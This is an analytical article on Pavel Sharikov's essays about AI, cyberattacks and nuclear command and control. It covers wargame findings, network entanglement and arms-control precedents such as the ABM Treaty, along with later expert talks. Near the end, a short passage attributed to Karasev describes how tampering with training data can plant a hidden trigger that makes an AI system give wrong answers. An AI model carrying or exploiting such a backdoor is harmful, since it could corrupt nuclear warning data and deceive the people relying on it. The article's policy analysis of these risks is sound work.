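The percentages for nuclear use represent about eight teams, so the difference between the first two groups may be chance. The pattern in the players' explanations is more convincing. Many players with only the weakness said it made them more careful about nuclear weapons because they doubted their own would work. Teams with the cyberweapon became overconfident. Of the 43 teams that wrote about disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 planned a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of military attack. Some teams without the cyberweapon included it in their plans anyway.

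The weakness also created a different danger, because some teams tried to make sure they could still retaliate by giving junior commanders authority to launch or planning to let machines do it. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders", an approach similar to the Soviet system in Sharikov's essay. Another told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear attack had taken place.

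These results count against the argument about pre-emption in Austin and Sharikov's 2016 article, but they support the article's concern about American interest in disabling an enemy's missiles before launch. A country that believes it can do this may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the 2018 essay's argument. The players faced an attack that would block their own launch orders, and they knew who could carry it out. They saw no forged missile warnings, and no third party tried to frame the neighbouring state. Each team made one set of decisions per scenario, with no live opponent to respond, so the game could not show how a crisis might escalate. The researchers deliberately made the cyberweapon more effective than a real one was likely to be. Only about one in six players had nuclear expertise, and a bad decision put no player's life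 at risk.

### How networks affect the danger

Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argued in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger depends on how a country builds its nuclear networks. Schneider distinguished networks with a few large hubs from those with many small centres and several routes between them. A network with few hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. An attacker who could knock out such a hub might be confident enough to start a nuclear war deliberately. The temptation is greatest if the network serves only nuclear forces, because the attacker then knows exactly what the attack will disable.

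Many countries use the same satellites, radio links or data centres for nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. If Russia attacked an American data centre to slow down a conventional air campaign, and the centre also processed nuclear warnings, American leaders might think Russia was blinding them before a nuclear strike. Schneider thought this kind of inadvertent escalation was most likely where entangled networks also depend on a few hubs. Entangled networks with many small centres are harder to knock out, but she expected more accidents in them because they are so complicated.

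Schneider considered attacks on data the most dangerous of all. Modern warning networks have many sensors, so corrupting one or two achieves little, but the sensors increasingly send their data to a few processing centres, where algorithms combine them. If someone altered the data there, operators might stop trusting anything on their screens. With forces on high alert and launch authority already delegated to junior officers, that confusion could lead to an accidental launch.

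Schneider comes closest to endorsing Sharikov's fear about false signals, although she is less concerned that leaders will believe a forgery than that nobody will know what to believe. Her argument also makes the 1979 false alarm less reassuring. Officers caught that error because they had data that did not pass through NORAD's computer, and this check would fail if every headquarters relied on the same processing centre.

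Schneider reasons about networks but does not test her reasoning. Her conclusions about distrust are hard to reconcile with her wargame, in which doubt about the command system usually made players hold back. The two are consistent only if doubt restrains leaders while the precautions they take, such as handing launch authority to subordinates, make accidents more likely.

The record of cyber conflict is more reassuring. Schneider summarises studies of large numbers of cyber operations, their use in conventional wars, and people's reactions in wargames and surveys. Researchers using all these methods found that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes help to calm them. Possible explanations are that the damage is usually temporary and that people react less emotionally to a cyberattack than to a bombing. These findings are strong evidence against cyberattacks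 in general leading to war, but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because a government may tolerate an attack on a power station but not one that seems to threaten its ability to retaliate.

### Why some governments may take more risks with AI

Neither the wargame nor the network analysis shows which governments would put AI where false data could do the most harm. Horowitz (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this depends mainly on how confident a government is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may think it worthwhile to risk using unreliable software in return for speed, while a confident government has little reason to do so.

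Horowitz expected North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to feel this temptation more than the United States. He also linked Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, to Russian fears of being weaker in a conventional war. So the two countries in Sharikov's essay may not behave alike, even though both have enough warheads to survive a first strike.

Horowitz thought people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. The early period is the most dangerous for nuclear warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that a computer report of American missiles was an error. An officer with a strong automation bias might not have questioned the report. AI warning software would also be trained on simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones,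 and might fail in unexpected ways. But Horowitz also thought that if AI detected launches sooner, leaders would have more time to check whether a warning was genuine.

Sharikov admitted that militaries had too little experience with AI to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability. The wargame offers some indirect support for his argument, because some of the teams that learned their command system was vulnerable chose to automate it. If governments did the same, fear of hackers would lead them to remove the kind of human check that caught the error in 1979.

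## Sharikov's proposals, their fate and the essay's reception

Sharikov doubted that defences or threats would stop cyberattacks on nuclear command, so he wanted governments to agree not to carry out such attacks. He and Austin had already called for restraint in 2016. The 2018 essay makes more specific proposals, though most get only a few sentences.

### The 2018 proposals

Sharikov asked for four things:

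- Arms control negotiators should put cyber incidents and AI on their agenda.
- The parties to those talks should promise not to attack certain critical infrastructure.
- Governments should write rules of engagement for military AI and discuss what goes into offensive systems.
- Each government should keep total control of its military AI research, but make it as open to civil society as possible.

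Sharikov did not say which infrastructure the pledge would protect or whether spying on it would count as an attack, and he gave no example of a rule of engagement. He also conceded that verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, was "nearly impossible".

The fourth proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Sharikov argued that an enemy who sees a cyberweapon can develop a remedy, which gives every government a reason to keep its research secret. He hoped that partnerships with private companies would let outsiders see some of what armed forces were doing, and pointed to the AI principles that Google published after the protests over Project Maven. They reminded him of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thought a useful moral guide for AI research. But the first law forbids robots from injuring humans, so it would rule out most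 weapons. Government control of military AI would also not have prevented the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since a private company had built the agents.

### What changed in 2019

Sharikov rewrote the essay a few months later for a wider audience. The EastWest Institute, a think tank that ran unofficial talks between rival countries, published it as *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*, and the geopolitical intelligence company Stratfor carried it on 30 May 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence, Cyberattacks and Nuclear Weapons*. Sharikov had already worked with one of the institute's vice-presidents on a 2017 policy brief, *Suggestions on Russia-U.S. Cooperation in Cybersecurity* (McConnell, Sharikov and Smekalova).

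Sharikov is more confident about the danger in the new version. In 2018 he wrote that there was no evidence that cyberweapons could attack nuclear facilities. He later wrote that there was no definite proof, but that command systems "are digital, hence the vulnerability exists". This goes too far, because an attacker still has to find a flaw and reach it.

Pavel Karasev, a researcher at IMEMO, a Moscow institute for international relations, made the case better in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020). He explained that old command systems are hard to attack because they are custom-built, cut off from public networks and too outdated to contain many hidden functions planted by outsiders. Modernisation is removing these protections. Isolation also fails if an insider carries malicious software into the building, which is how Karasev says attackers infected Iran's nuclear facilities.

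Sharikov's proposals changed too. The 2018 essay had only recommended thinking about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, but he now said it could serve as the basis for an agreement on AI cyberweapons. Since relations were too poor for official negotiations, he wanted to begin with Track 2 talks, unofficial discussions between experts from several countries. He asked the United States, Russia and China to reveal under what conditions they would use cyberweapons. He also proposed that the American and Russian leaders jointly declare that they did not intend to attack each other's critical infrastructure, this time naming nuclear command and control as an example.

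Sharikov was less clear about verification. He wrote that the two countries would find it nearly impossible to agree on verification, then called it a "crucial element" of any agreement. He also stopped discussing a third-party attack, and so dropped his main argument for a pledge, that it would help leaders recognise an attack neither government had ordered.

### The ABM Treaty as a model

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted the interceptors each country could build to shoot down incoming missiles. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory and allowed each two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Sharikov described the treaty as an acceptance of mutual vulnerability in place of an arms race.

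The two countries accepted that their cities would be vulnerable. Suppose 100 Russian warheads survive an American first strike. If the United States can shoot down all 100, Russia cannot retaliate, and the United States might gain from attacking. The treaty left both countries' cities exposed, which kept each side's threat of retaliation credible.

An exposed command system weakens a country's ability to retaliate, because cutting off launch orders stops its warheads as surely as an interceptor would. Sharikov's 2018 suggestion that policy makers "think about similar vulnerabilities" could mean that each country should leave its command system open to attack, but such an agreement would weaken the nuclear balance he wanted to save. A more sensible reading is that both countries should give up a weapon that could prevent the other from retaliating, as they gave up large missile defences.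 In that case, the treaty limiting missile defences is a good model for the agreement's purpose, and each side should remain free to protect its own command system.

The ABM Treaty is a poor model for how to limit cyberweapons, because satellites can photograph an interceptor site but cannot see code. The political scientist Joseph Nye pointed out in Project Syndicate's *Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia* that a single line of code, or the user's intention, may be all that separates a weapon from a harmless program. Leaving the ABM Treaty also required six months' notice, which President George W. Bush gave in December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. A national missile defence would then have taken years to build, whereas a government could break a promise about cyberweapons in minutes without anyone noticing.

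### Two closer precedents

Another part of the ABM Treaty is closer to what Sharikov wanted. Each country used its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance, and Article XII forbade interfering with them. The article does not specify a method of interference, so hacking a satellite would presumably break the rule just as blinding it with a laser would. The treaty also set up a joint commission where the two countries could discuss unintended interference. A similar body could help clear up misunderstandings about intrusions into nuclear command.

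The rule protected only the means of verification. It did not cover launch orders, and it covered a warning satellite only if it also helped to check compliance. New START contained the same rule, which lapsed with the treaty in February 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) notes that experts had considered extending non-interference explicitly to cyberattacks and to more countries. It recommends that governments discuss whether the idea could apply to AI in nuclear systems, including which targets should be off limits.

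The other precedent is the 1971 *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it because a technical malfunction or misread incident might start a nuclear war. Under Article 3, each must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. So if American officers found an intruder in their warning network and feared a Russian attack, the United States would have to notify Russia.

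This is the best match for Sharikov's third-party attack, although he doesn't mention it in either version of the essay. It works even if the attacker is unknown, because a government has to report only what it sees on its own systems. It has no expiry date, but it doesn't forbid the interference itself, so a no-attack pledge would add that prohibition. A government in a crisis may also not want to tell its rival that its warning system is failing.

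The two countries also have a way to send such messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, described a permanent link between Washington and Moscow that staff test every two hours and can use for messages unconnected with any treaty. They argued that the centres had proved valuable, but admitted that it is hard to measure how much they reduce the risk of war.

### Whether a pledge would help

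Sharikov argued that if an attack came despite the pledge, leaders would have "at least some guarantee that the attack is not official". They could then punish whoever was responsible in proportion, without starting a nuclear war. But he also thought it almost impossible to establish who was behind a cyberattack. If so, a government could sign the pledge, break it and deny responsibility.

The pledge reassures leaders only if they already have some trust in the other government, and they are likely to trust it least in a crisis. As a rough example, American leaders might find an intruder in their command system and, before considering the pledge, think Russia and a third party equally likely to be responsible. If they believe the pledge halved the chance of a Russian attack, the probability that Russia was responsible falls from one half to one third. If they believe Russia would have attacked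 despite signing, the probability stays at one half.

Experience with a similar promise is discouraging. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed at the United Nations that states should not use cyberattacks to intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. That December, hackers cut off electricity to many Ukrainians, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies carrying out such operations. The 2015 norm was voluntary, and Karasev classes it as "soft law", but a joint political declaration like the one Sharikov proposed in 2019 would not be binding either.

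The best defense of an unverifiable pledge is that it can still change what people do. A leader who discovers an intruder would have a reason to call the other side before responding, and even an hour's delay could be enough to find an error. Officials in each government could also cite the pledge to object when a commander proposes attacking the rival's nuclear network.

A pledge can also discourage cheating, because attribution is often slow rather than impossible. Investigators discovered the SolarWinds hack, a large spying operation against American networks, in December 2020, and the United States formally blamed Russian intelligence the following April. Four months is too slow for a president with ten minutes to decide. But a government that expects to be exposed later has to consider the diplomatic damage, which is greater if it has broken a public promise. This is a good reason to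 make the pledge, as long as nobody treats the pledge as proof that an attack came from a third party.

### Expert talks and government policy since 2019

Harvard's Belfer Center published a joint paper on possible US–Russian cyber rules in June 2021. Zabierek and two other Americans wrote one half and Sharikov wrote the other, and the two teams did not communicate while writing. Both teams still concluded that a binding treaty was out of reach for the time being and that the two countries should consider banning cyber operations against certain critical systems, above all nuclear weapons systems. The Americans thought governments could pursue such a ban outside a formal treaty.

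The Americans set five conditions for negotiations, including agreed standards for attribution and costly signals of good faith, while Sharikov wanted the United States to be more open to talks without preconditions. The Americans also hesitated to endorse his view that a cyberattack could lead to war between the two countries, because there had been no significant example.

Sharikov's half fills some of the gaps in his earlier essays. He proposed separate military and diplomatic talks, so that disputes about election interference would not hold up discussion of nuclear command. The military talks would define a cyberweapon and a cyberattack and set out which acts would bring a military response. Ideally, the two countries would also agree on a procedure for attribution, and when both concluded that no state was behind an attack, they would treat it as a crime and cooperate. Such a procedure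 is much better than relying on the pledge to show that an attack was unofficial. It would still be too slow to use during a missile alarm, and the country under suspicion would have to share evidence about its own hackers.

For a few months the two governments moved in this direction. Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021 and agreed to set up a cyber working group, according to the Center for the National Interest's *Can the US and Russia Agree on Cyber Rules?* (2021). Biden also gave Putin a list of 16 types of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits, which was close to Sharikov's second proposal. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended this effort.

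The Track 2 talks that Sharikov had asked for took place. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, began conversations in Moscow in 2019 and ran a formal dialogue online in 2020 and 2021. Sharikov took part, along with a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces and former Pentagon officials. NTI published their ideas in *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), though participants did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

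The group's first recommendation is a stronger form of Sharikov's pledge. Both countries would stay out of each other's nuclear command and warning systems, even for spying, since the victim might mistake spying software for a weapon. Either country could make a "non-targeting pledge" on its own first. The group argued that neither side would lose much useful intelligence. This is doubtful, because a government in a crisis would badly want to know whether its rival was preparing to launch. Sharikov had written in 2021 that most countries would want to keep the right to spy.

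Another recommendation is that any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent should need approval from the person who can order a nuclear strike. This would make a pledge harder to break by accident or because a subordinate was overeager. Each government could adopt this rule without trusting the other.

To deal with false alarms, the group wanted to revive a plan from 2000 for a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches around the clock. The centre never opened, because the governments could not agree on tax and legal liability and Russia grew more worried about American missile defences. An online version would give officers a second source of data if, as Schneider fears, they stopped trusting their own screens. But a country that was attacking would not report its launches, so a lack of American launch data would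 not prove to a Russian officer that an alarm was false.

The group also wanted both countries to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage nuclear command or warning systems. That exception would keep the threat in the case that worried Sharikov most, a third party's attack on those systems.

Sharikov had wanted to add cyberattack and AI to the official arms control agenda. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the main framework for that agenda, in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warned that the United States, Russia and China were all seeking to modernise their arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons.

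China's growing arsenal is another problem for a model based on a two-party treaty. CISAC's *Averting AI Armageddon* describes a shift from a nuclear order with two leading powers to a less stable one with three. A promise between Washington and Moscow would not cover Chinese operations, and Sharikov's proposed 2019 declaration left China out.

Governments have made a little more progress on who decides to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control that decision, but Russia did not join the statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it. Neither text would do much to reduce the danger Sharikov described, because a president who decides in person can still act on false data.

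### Reception and other Russian views

The essay received modest attention, and much of it went to the 2019 version. The Michael Dukakis Institute read Sharikov's suggestions on Stratfor and welcomed them in a newsletter item, *The Danger of AI in Cyberattacks and Nuclear Weapons*, which offered its own AI programme as a place to discuss how conflicts escalate. The item did not examine whether the ABM Treaty was a suitable model.

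Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023) list the 2018 essay in the references of *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, which compares how Americans and Russians talk about AI and nuclear stability. As their title suggests, they put more weight on governments' choices and beliefs than Sharikov, who mostly reasoned from what the technology could do.

His 2021 paper may have had more influence on policy experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites it for the statement that deterrence policies are ineffective against cyber threats, although the same document later says that cyberattacks can be deterred. No direct published criticism of the 2018 essay is known. His American co-authors came closest when they expressed doubt about escalation.

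Other Russian specialists share many of Sharikov's worries but are more cautious in their claims about AI. Karasev considered AI's effect on nuclear command still hypothetical and thought it had equal potential to strengthen or weaken stability. Better analysis of sensor data, for example, could make Russia less likely to launch missiles because of a false warning. Sharikov mentions no such benefit in either version of his essay.

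Karasev was also more precise about how an attacker might deceive AI, whereas Sharikov wrote only of deceiving computers and sending false signals. Someone who tampers with a system's training data can plant a hidden trigger, so that the system behaves normally until it receives a particular pattern and then gives the wrong answer.

Karasev and Sharikov have similar views on diplomacy. Karasev thought Russia and the United States should prioritise reducing third-party threats to nuclear command and missile defence. He cited a 2013 agreement between Putin and President Barack Obama on building confidence in cyberspace as evidence that the two countries could cooperate before agreeing on terminology. But he expected broader rules to emerge first within groups of like-minded states, whereas Sharikov hoped that a deal between Moscow and Washington would persuade the rest of the world to follow.

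The European Leadership Network found that Russian writing on AI and nuclear weapons comes from two communities that seldom overlap. Military authors discuss technical matters such as early warning in their own journals, while international relations scholars write about stability and arms control. Sharikov belongs to the second group, which may be why he gave so little weight to the encyclopaedia entry on AI in Russia's missile forces.
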